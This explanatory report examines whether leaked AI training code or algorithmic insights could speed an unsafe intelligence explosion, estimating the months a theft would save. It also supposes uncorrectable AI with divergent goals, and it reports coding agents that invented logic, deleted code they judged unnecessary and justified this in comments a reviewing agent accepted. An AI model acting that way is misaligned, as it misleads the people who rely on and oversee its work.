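# Would leaked source code raise the risk of an unsafe intelligence explosion?

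## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

An intelligence explosion is an accelerating feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems. Some researchers think such a loop could quickly take AI far beyond human ability, and they have worried for years about who would start it. In the simplest version of the worry, a careful team has nearly built an AI that can improve itself, but is holding it back until the team knows how to control the result. Then the code leaks, and a careless team takes it, skips the remaining precautions and runs the system first.

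The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought people would then need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

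Worries about leaks depend on that condition. An intelligence explosion is unsafe if the resulting systems do not reliably do what their makers intend and no one can correct them. Developers usually patch software that misbehaves, but the fear is that these systems would be too capable for anyone to patch. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a reason to expect misbehaviour. He said that developers grow today's models more than they build them, and that he did not think it safe to assume the models will do exactly what their designers want.

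In this report, the leader is the team that is ahead in AI capability, and a follower is a team behind it that might receive leaked material. The lead is the gap between them, measured in months unless a formal model defines it otherwise. A leak is any unauthorised loss of secrecy, whether through theft, an accident, a departing employee or an AI agent. Deliberate publication is not a leak, though it can give followers the same material.

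### How the question arose

The question comes from a time when many people pictured a future AI as a program that someone would write. The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of self-improving AI. According to notes Open Philanthropy (2011) published of a conversation with the institute, one of its main research questions was how to build something that can keep modifying its own source code while keeping the same overall goal. In that picture the code was the AI, so a leak would give the whole AI to anyone with a copy and an adequate computer.

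A reader commenting on *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, asked what security a Friendly AI project would need, and whether leaked code in the hands of a less scrupulous team would make an unfriendly intelligence explosion more likely. "Friendly AI" was the institute's name for an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself. Another commenter suggested that the work should instead be open source, so that outsiders could see nobody had hijacked it.

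In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, published a list of 25 strategic questions under the title *AI Risk & Opportunity*. None is specifically about leaks. The closest are number 3, on which open problems are safe to discuss, number 4, on how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, and number 17, on how much a team building Friendly AI must spend on security. Muehlhauser noted in the opening post of the series that number 17 came out of a workshop held after a 2011 conference, but he listed it without explanation.

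In a longer essay, *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser argued that most of the research he wanted on safe AI architectures would, if completed, bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to build. He saw no way around this, because nobody could build a friendly AI without doing that research. A careful team might therefore have to hide its safety research too.

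He also reproduced researcher Daniel Dewey's summary of why a bad explosion was the default. Dewey reasoned that most AIs would act to become more intelligent, and that their goals would have little overlap with human values unless engineers put significant effort into building that overlap in. The worry depends heavily on this premise that a safe AI is harder to make than an unsafe one. If it were no harder, a careless team would have no safety work to skip, and a leak would mainly change when the explosion happened and who controlled it.

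The premise also implies that the early version of the worry applies when the machinery for self-improvement works but the goals are still unfinished, or when a thief substitutes his own goals. If the careful team had finished, a thief who ran an exact copy of its code would get an AI with the careful team's goals.

By 2016 people at AI companies were discussing the worry. OpenAI, then a few weeks old, was promising to share its research. Demis Hassabis, who led the rival laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that this approach was "actually very dangerous", and sent a link to a blog post by the writer Scott Alexander, *Should AI Be Open?* Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied on 2 January with a summary of Alexander's concern. If there is a hard takeoff (a very fast intelligence explosion), and a safe AI is harder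 to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe one.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup." The exchange, from court documents in Musk's lawsuit against the company, appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). OpenAI (2024) had already quoted the conclusion in its public reply to the suit. Sutskever was writing about publication, but a follower can use the material whether it is published or stolen. His version of the worry adds hardware to the older one.

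### What deep learning changed

Hardware had entered the argument because of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems. Programmers write a training program instead of specifying the system's behaviour line by line. The program runs on thousands of chips and adjusts billions of numbers, the model weights, until the model does well on a huge body of data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, traces modern AI capability to computing power, data and algorithms. Leaked source code would reveal part of the algorithms but would not supply the chips. According to the study, a stolen training recipe is valuable only to a team with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

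So a copy of the code is no longer a copy of the AI. But leaks have also become harder to prevent, because a valuable secret can be very small. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that many of his industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation is enough to convey some of them. A secret can therefore leak without anyone copying a file. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, also applies secrecy to more than code. Even its "token" grade means an understanding that some people want to keep code, architecture and some ideas from outsiders.

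The need for chips also limits who could be a follower. A follower today has to be a company or a state, or someone with access to the computers of one, whereas on the old picture a hobbyist with a stolen program might have ended the world. It is uncertain how long this limit will hold. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability) before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thought this most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build, if software rather than computing power limits progress, if individuals can afford much more computing power, and if organisations are bad at keeping software secret, which might happen because their security is poor or because somebody is willing to extort the secrets from researchers.

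Bergal presented this as an intuition drawn from the machine learning of the time, when small teams with far fewer resources soon reproduced the results of large organisations. She was not sure it deserved to be a separate class of scenario, but it does show what would have to change for a leak to become as dangerous as the early writers supposed.

### Two routes to harm

A leak could lead to an unsafe intelligence explosion directly, if the follower uses the leaked material to build the dangerous system, or indirectly, if the leader sees its lead shrink and takes less care with its own system. In the indirect case, the explosion may begin in the laboratory that lost the code. Ladish and Heim described both routes in 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They argued that better security would make it harder for incautious actors to develop AGI and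 would ease the competitive pressure on the organisations already trying. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already described the mechanism behind the indirect route in *Racing to the precipice*, a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a reason to finish first, even if that requires skimping on safety.

Neither route works unless several things happen in turn.

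| Link | Direct route | Indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| Material gets out | Someone outside the leader's team obtains code, documents or know-how | The leader also learns of the loss, or suspects it |
| It reaches a capable team | The follower has the chips, data and engineers for a large training run | The leader thinks the follower has them |
| It is usable | The follower can make the material work on its own systems | The leader expects the follower to manage this |
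| It saves meaningful time | The follower arrives earlier than its own research would have brought it | The lead shrinks, or seems to |
| It changes how much care someone takes | A less careful team now runs a system that a more careful one would have run | The leader cuts testing or safety work to stay ahead |

The direct route also requires that an explosion be possible with the chips the follower owns, but it does not strictly require the follower to win. Bergal also raised the case in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it cannot protect the world against an unsafe one that arrives soon afterwards. A leak could then do harm by making the unsafe system arrive sooner, even though the careful team finished first.

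Most of the right-hand column concerns what the leader believes. If a spy copies the code and nobody notices, the follower speeds up and the leader carries on as before, so only the direct route applies. A leak that the leader notices but the follower never manages to use might speed up only the leader. The leader could also hurry because it wrongly believes a theft took place.

Ladish and Heim support the opening link by pointing to how many people and machines touch a modern AI system. The paper on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The work ran on cloud computers whose operating system kernel alone can exceed 20 million lines of code, and a malicious browser plug-in on one developer's machine might be enough to steal source code. They expected states, which are among the most capable hackers, to take an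 interest for military and commercial reasons. A state that believed AGI was strategically important would have enough motive even if it was wrong. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, and the two were appealing for more investment in the field. They did not estimate how likely a theft was.

The time a follower gains from a leak depends on when it would have found the technique without the leak. If it would have done so a month later, it gains a month, however much the leader spent discovering the technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

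The worry assumes that the leader is the more careful team. If it is the less careful one, a leak to a more cautious rival could lower the risk. Ladish and Heim expected insufficiently responsible or malicious actors to be the ones who target AGI developers. That is a reasonable guess about thieves, but it fits accidental leaks less well. If an employee posts code on a public website by mistake, careful and careless teams can both get it, and the effect on risk depends on which of them have the chips to use it.

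Because every link has to hold, the chance of harm by either route is smaller than the chance of a leak. If the five links were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 33 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, it would hold about 3 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and the links are probably not independent. A state that can break into a well-defended company may well also have the engineers and chips to use what it finds, and a thief who lacks them can, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, sell the material to someone who has them.

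## What would leaked source code give another team?

What another team gains depends on what leaked. The source code of a company that develops large AI models is, in the ordinary sense, its training code and the software around its finished models. The company also has experiment results, data recipes, model weights, and its researchers' unwritten knowledge. These can leak with or without the code, and some may be more useful than the code.

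### What a developer holds

The day after training code leaked, a competent follower could read it and find the model's design, the settings of the training run and the small fixes that kept the run stable. It could copy some of these straight into its own programs. One published example, listed in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' catalogue, is gradient clipping, a few lines of code that scale down any abnormally large adjustment to the weights so that it does not wreck the run. Bigger pieces would take longer to reuse, because a developer writes its training code around its own machines and internal tools. The follower also couldn't always tell from the code why the developer made its choices.

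A trained language model by itself only produces text. Other software, called scaffolding or a harness, gives it instructions, lets it search the web or run code, feeds the results back to it and determines when a task is done. A follower could probably use a leaked harness sooner than any other leaked material except the weights, by connecting it to a model it already has. The harness might work less well with that model if the original developer had trained its own model to use it.

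Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pay special attention to cheap methods of this kind and fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on a finished model. These methods could let a small team, or even one person, get more out of a publicly available model without paying for a full training run. The follower therefore does not need to be a company or state with a huge stock of chips to use this material.

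A follower that had the leader's experiment results could skip experiments that had already failed and start from settings that worked. In 2022, for example, researchers found that many large models were too big for the amount of data used to train them, and that a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same computing power. A team that learned this early could have changed its next training run without any new code. It would still have had to pay for the run, and results from one design or dataset do not always hold for another.

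Spending by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives a rough idea of what such records might save. The company reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The gap suggests that the final run was a small part of the total cost, though it does not measure the cost of experiments, because a company uses its hardware for many things.

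A data recipe describes how to collect, clean, mix or generate training data. With a leaked recipe, a follower could start filtering its own web pages the next day, or use a model to write practice questions and answers. But it would not have the data itself, and if the recipe depended on licensed archives or work by paid experts, the follower would have to buy or recreate them.

Model weights need the least further work to use. A follower with enough chips could run the model and fine-tune it for its own purposes, but it would not know how to build the next one.

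Researchers also know things that aren't in any file, such as why the team abandoned a promising design or which warning signs come before a failed run. Another team could ask about these things if it hired one of them. But one researcher rarely knows every setting, and in a large company sees only part of the work.

### Algorithmic insights

The same idea often appears in several of these places, so it helps to name the idea itself. In a study RAND published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems materially better, for instance more efficient or easier to deploy. The definition covers both an idea and a working implementation of it. It excludes chips, raw datasets and weights. It also excludes general public knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into something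 proprietary.

The study sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them:

- **Training.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised parts and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The model can therefore grow without a matching rise in computing cost.
- **Post-training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Further training then rewards the main model for answers that the second model rates highly.
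- **Inference**, meaning the use of a finished model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which gets answers to users sooner.

The boundaries are loose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves list mixture-of-experts under inference in the main text and under training in an appendix.

All three techniques are public now, so nobody would gain by stealing them. To show how a theft might once have helped, the study gives the example of a rival that obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before researchers described it publicly. The rival could have made every language model it trained afterward much more useful, although the theft would not have given it a model.

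### Why some insights leak more easily

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: size, access, medium and observability. Transferability and shelf life affect how much an insight is worth to a thief.

| Property | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it contain? | One person can memorise a trick for writing prompts, but a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines |
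| Access | How many people need it for their work? | Each extra employee or contractor is another possible source of a leak |
| Medium | Does it exist as code, documents, slides, weights or memory? | A thief copies a file in one way and gets a person to talk in another |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it from the product? | A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, while anyone can see that a model reasons at length before it answers |
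| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? | A general technique is useful to more teams than a narrow one |
| Shelf life | How soon will something better replace it, or someone else discover it? | The thief's advantage ends when either happens |

The study uses a story about an imaginary developer to show how quickly one secret can spread through several media. The developer has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on another team asks how the recipe depends on the choice of data. A summary would have been enough, but a colleague pastes the whole recipe, with its settings and the analysis behind it, into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. To steal the recipe, a thief now needs access to only one of those employees' accounts or to the laptop.

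Larger secrets are harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between a secret's size and its value. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It is one of the most important ideas in the field, and it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their judgement is informed by consultations with 20 experts, and the study does not estimate what any particular theft would cost.

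### Weights compared with insights

Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they are only one model, which loses value as better models appear. A stolen insight is useful only to a follower with the chips, data and skilled people to apply it, but that follower can adapt it to its own equipment and use it in every later model. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

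Stolen weights can also help a team build later models. The team can work out some of the techniques used to make the stolen model, and if the model is good enough to do AI research, the team can use it to help develop a successor.

Weights and insights also differ enormously in size. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario in which AI takes over most AI research by 2027, assumes that stealing a leading model's weights means moving about 2 terabytes of data. For insights, Dean considered the 10 kilobytes of text from the past month that would be most useful to a rival, and counted a defence as successful if it kept the loss to 1 kilobyte, or about 170 words of English. He described the difference as around a million times, but 2 terabytes is about two billion times as much as 1 kilobyte.

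He chose 1 kilobyte as a threshold rather than measuring a real secret, and many leaks would be larger. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, would be 2 megabytes, which is still only a millionth of the size of the weights.

Size determines which defences work. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data can leave them. If the limit were 770 kilobytes a second, copying out 2 terabytes would take a month, giving the company time to notice. One kilobyte would take about a thousandth of a second and would look like any other message.

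A company also cannot keep its insights only on those servers, because researchers use the insights all day, on laptops and in meetings. In April 2025 Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights. His numbers are rough, but even if they are wrong, a security team cannot detect a secret leaving in someone's memory, because no data is transferred.

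### Rebuilding code with AI

A follower may be able to get some of a developer's code without a leak. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Companies often ship only the binary, which lacks the programmers' comments and often many of the names they gave to parts of the program. Reconstructing readable source code from a binary, called decompilation, used to be extremely slow.

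In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists decompiled video games together, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years to decompile. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Encounter said recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sped up the work considerably, provided people guided them and reviewed the code. Mostly functional AI-written copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office products were appearing at the same time.

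Many of the game projects aim for source code that compiles into exactly the same bytes as the original, so an AI agent can test each attempt automatically and keep trying until one passes. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the sudden progress mainly to this automatic check, although many of the projects in the news also built on five or six years of volunteer work.

In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) described running agents without such a test. In the first month, four agents decompiled about 80 percent of the shooting game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, and their version started up and loaded its maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong because the agents had invented some of the logic and removed parts they judged unnecessary. A reviewing agent accepted these changes because the other agents had written comments justifying them. Heumann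 concluded that he needed an automatic check against the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (2026), 83 percent of the game's functions now match the original exactly.

Old games are easier targets in one respect, because a model may have read about them during training. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing agents on 19 new programs that experts wrote and kept private. The programs average about 16,900 lines, and some versions have added protections against analysis. Agents had to show that they understood a program, for instance by working out an unknown file format well enough to decode files, but they did not have to write out its source code.

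In the standard public setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5 percent of the graded cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9 percent. With its safeguards off and no spending limit, GPT-6 Astra reached 88.0 percent in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though picking out the correct attempt was still difficult. The protections cut Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, whereas Astra largely kept its score but spent 1.5 times as much for each point. A developer can no longer count on such protections to hide how its software works.

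Very large programs are still awkward for models to handle. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) found that three models roughly matched the best human on two small challenges. But it also examined 4,000 real programs and found that, after decompilation, between 1.9 and 39.1 percent of the programs in each group were too long for a model to read at once, even one that can take a million tokens (short pieces of text). An agent has to work through such a program in parts.

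These methods expose the software that a developer ships, including desktop and phone apps and agent programs that run on a customer's computer. One such program is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whose source code has already leaked. A leak of shipped software gives a follower less than it once did, since a strong model could help rebuild much of it anyway. The original source would still save work, and it would include the comments and any unfinished features that the developer removed before release. Heumann, a hobbyist, tried several agent programs on his project and found that the choice barely mattered. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that a leaked agent program may be worth less than the model it runs.

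Training code is different because it stays inside the company, so an agent has no binary to work from. A follower could ask an AI to write a new training program from published research, but would have no original to check it against. Comparing two binaries is quick and takes little compute, but testing a training recipe requires training a model with it and measuring the result, which can occupy thousands of chips at full scale. Leaked training code and experiment results would let a follower skip many of those tests.

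## How much time would stolen research save?

Leaked research can save a follower time and computing power, and each can partly replace the other. A team with better algorithms needs fewer chips to reach a given level of performance, and extra chips can make up for worse algorithms. To estimate how many months a theft would save, researchers measure algorithms and chips on one scale.

### Effective compute

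The usual scale is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A training method that needs half the computation for the same performance doubles a developer's effective compute without any new chips. A team with 10,000 chips has the same effective compute as a rival with 30,000 of the same chips if its algorithms are three times as efficient.

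We can also convert a gap in effective compute into time if we know how fast effective compute grows. If it doubles every three months, a team with a quarter of the leader's effective compute is six months behind.

The scale works less well for distillation, in which a team trains a new model on the output of a more capable one. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing model but does not let a developer surpass the best models with the same compute. A follower that relies on distillation may therefore seem closer to taking the lead than it is.

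### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) produced the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use in their study of stolen insights. Ho's team gathered results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. For each one they knew the publication date, the number of weights, the amount of training data and how well the model predicted the next word in a standard collection of text.

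Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size *N* and its training data *D*. In simplified form:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho and colleagues then assumed that algorithmic progress makes each weight and each word of data count for more every year, at a steady exponential rate, and fitted that rate to the scores. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

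Extended over nine years, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues warned that they never observed a gain that large, and that some innovations might do little for small models.

Their equation also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. This is a serious problem for studying leaks, because a leak matters only if one developer has something the others lack. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the Epoch AI post, accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

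Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also estimated a gain of about three times a year in *The Price of Progress*, but they measured the cost of using finished models. They combined benchmark scores with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given score fell by 5 to 10 times a year among the best-value models. Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove those effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The agreement with Ho and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, but a method that makes a model cheaper to run does not necessarily make it cheaper to train.

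Later estimates disagree much more. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. It compares the original 2019 model with the winning entries in a public contest, where programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. The contest keeps the data fixed and records every winning entry.

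Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got almost the same figure, 1.57 times a year, by training small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. A thief who took only the model code would therefore have missed the larger gain. But Patel and Han think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The efficiency figures don't include this benefit, so they could understate the value of stolen training code to a follower attempting its first very large run.

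Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates and got about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. Ho's best guess is now 10× a year, and he gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. His new estimate includes post-training, which his earlier study left out.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is close to what matters here because it measures how quickly followers can catch up. But the followers in the data could already learn from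 published papers and the leader's products, so part of that speed reflects progress they can make without stealing anything.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates are calculated as if an algorithm improved efficiency by the same factor in small training runs as in giant ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without well-known innovations. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, whatever the size of the run.

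The big exception was the transformer. The researchers compared it with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low standard of performance, and about 29 times less to reach a higher one. The researchers then extended the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which was well below that of the largest runs. At that scale, they estimated a total gain from all the innovations of about 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. Measured in doublings, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale, the transformer and the 2022 finding about how to balance model size against training data.

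The models in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the study extrapolates its results over about five orders of magnitude of compute. Small errors in the slope would greatly change the estimates at the largest scales.

If the pattern holds, a stolen method helps a follower most when its training runs are nearly as large as the leader's. In the study's extrapolation, the advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 percent for each 4.1-fold increase in compute. At that rate, a follower with 3.3 times less compute than the leader would still get about two-thirds of the leader's multiplier, and a team with a thousandth of the compute would get about a tenth. Differences in scale would therefore matter little in a theft between large rivals, but a university group or a hobbyist would lose most of the benefit.

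*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. A follower already at that limit would gain nothing from stealing better algorithms until it got more chips.

Scale also makes some leaked records more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps a lot at scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so developers may have to use a lot of compute to find out which methods work. A follower with the leader's results from large runs would already know which ones work.

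### A worked example

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues multiply a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms by fivefold yearly growth in the training compute of leading models, so effective compute grows 15-fold each year. The fivefold figure may be slightly high. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But chips are getting cheaper, so computing power grows faster than spending.

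Suppose the leader has 3.3 times as much compute as the follower, and algorithms that are a year ahead and therefore three times as efficient. The leader then has 10 times the follower's effective compute. If both teams keep growing at the rates above, the lead is:

12 months × log(10) / log(15) ≈ 10 months

If the follower steals all the leader's algorithms and can use them at once, only the difference in chips remains. The ratio then falls from 10 to 3.3, and the lead to about 5 months.

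The theft saved about 5 months, even though the stolen algorithms were a year ahead, because algorithms are only part of what moves a team forward. The year's lead in algorithms tripled the follower's effective compute, which was already growing 15-fold a year and would have tripled in about 5 months anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft could compress years of progress. On these numbers, a theft would save two years only if the follower's algorithms were almost five years behind.

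A single stolen idea can still save a lot of time. Ho and colleagues calculated that the 2022 finding about model size and data cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four. In this example, stealing such a finding would save 3 to 6 months if the follower had no other way to learn it.

A real follower would probably get less than the full benefit, because some of the code would not fit its machines and some of the stolen methods would overlap with its own. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, they got a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. If half the gains, measured in doublings, transferred, the follower's algorithms would become 1.7 times as efficient. The lead would fall from 10 months to about 8, so the theft would save less than two and a half months.

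The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows how much time the follower would save by stealing algorithms that are a year ahead, if training compute still grows fivefold a year and everything transfers.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Source of the rate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, the training contest | 2.7 months |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, the scaling experiments | 3.8 months |
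| 2.5 times | Tadepalli, the pooled estimate | 4.4 months |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4.9 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, Ho's current best guess | 7.1 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, the top of its range | 8.6 months |

The highest rate is almost 40 times the lowest, but the time saved varies only by a factor of about three. The time saved can't exceed 12 months, because the stolen algorithms are 12 months ahead. It would reach 12 months if neither team were adding chips, since better algorithms would then be the only source of growth.

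### One theft or continuing access

How the lead changes after the theft depends on why the follower was behind. If the follower can do research as fast as the leader but started later, the theft permanently closes the gap in algorithms, and the lead stays at 5 months.

But suppose the follower learns most new methods from the leader, through publications, hiring and studying its products, and usually gets them a year late. The theft gives it the leader's current algorithms, but nothing newer will reach it through these channels for another year, while the leader keeps improving. Six months after the theft, the lead has grown back to about 8 months, and after a year it is back to 10.

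For the same reason, a follower that is slow to use the stolen methods benefits less. If it takes three months to build them into its own software, the leader is three months further ahead by then, and the theft saves less than four months.

A spy who stays in place or an undetected intruder keeps the lead from growing back. If each new idea reaches the follower within a month, the lead stays just under 6 months for as long as the access lasts. Over several years, this helps the follower much more than one large theft would. A developer that discovers an intruder and shuts him out can therefore recover much of its lead by continuing its research.

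### Why the leader stays ahead

In the example, a follower that steals all of the leader's algorithms is still 5 months behind, because the leader has more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the general pattern through two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more teams can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a team with a fixed budget can reach a higher level. When everyone gets a new method, smaller teams reach what used to be the frontier, but the biggest spenders use it to move the frontier forward.

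Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that every developer gets each improvement. In practice, they note, leading developers had become reluctant to publish, so algorithmic advances spread mainly when employees changed jobs, information leaked or another team made the same discovery. A leak shares the leader's advance with other developers, so the leader loses the advantage of having it alone but keeps the advantage of its larger budget.

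Secrecy can therefore slow smaller developers down, though perhaps only for a while. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with modest budgets catch up with the frontier, and concludes that they still do in the long run if some algorithmic progress is shared.

The leader's advantage also shrinks near a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer improves them much. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up in such cases. The leader's advantage can also matter less if a dangerous capability appears at a fixed level of performance. Once the follower reaches that level, the danger exists even if the leader is far ahead. In the example above, a complete theft would let the follower reach it 5 months sooner.

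### How quickly rivals catch up without stealing

Observed lags between developers give a rough check on these figures, because a theft cannot save more time than the follower would have needed without it. The best-known recent case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's full o1 model on several tests.

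Ho finds this less surprising if software improves several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. A thief who stole OpenAI's method on the day of the release would have gained at most about four months on DeepSeek. An earlier theft could have gained more. In November 2023, 14 months before R1's release, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which later led to o1.

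Comparisons of closed and open-weight models suggest similar lags. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Earlier work cited in *The Price of Progress* put the open-weight lag at a few months to a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

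These lags fit the worked example fairly well, but they compare released models, and a developer may have used a method internally for months before releasing anything. The lags also depend on the test, since a follower can be three months behind on a popular benchmark and further behind on harder work. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models on difficult science questions in November 2025, open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models mostly had the highest scores.

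Theft saves more time than these lags suggest when competitors can't work out the method from the product, or when the leader doesn't release it.

### Soviet atomic espionage

The best-studied comparison is the Soviet theft of American and British atomic bomb research. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing information to Soviet intelligence. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb.

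Fuchs passed on negative results as well as designs. In early 1945 he reported that plutonium made in a reactor was likely to start its chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another. Los Alamos had turned instead to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. His warning could save Soviet physicists from spending time on a plutonium gun bomb. In June 1945, weeks before the first American test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the implosion bomb, including its main parts and their dimensions.

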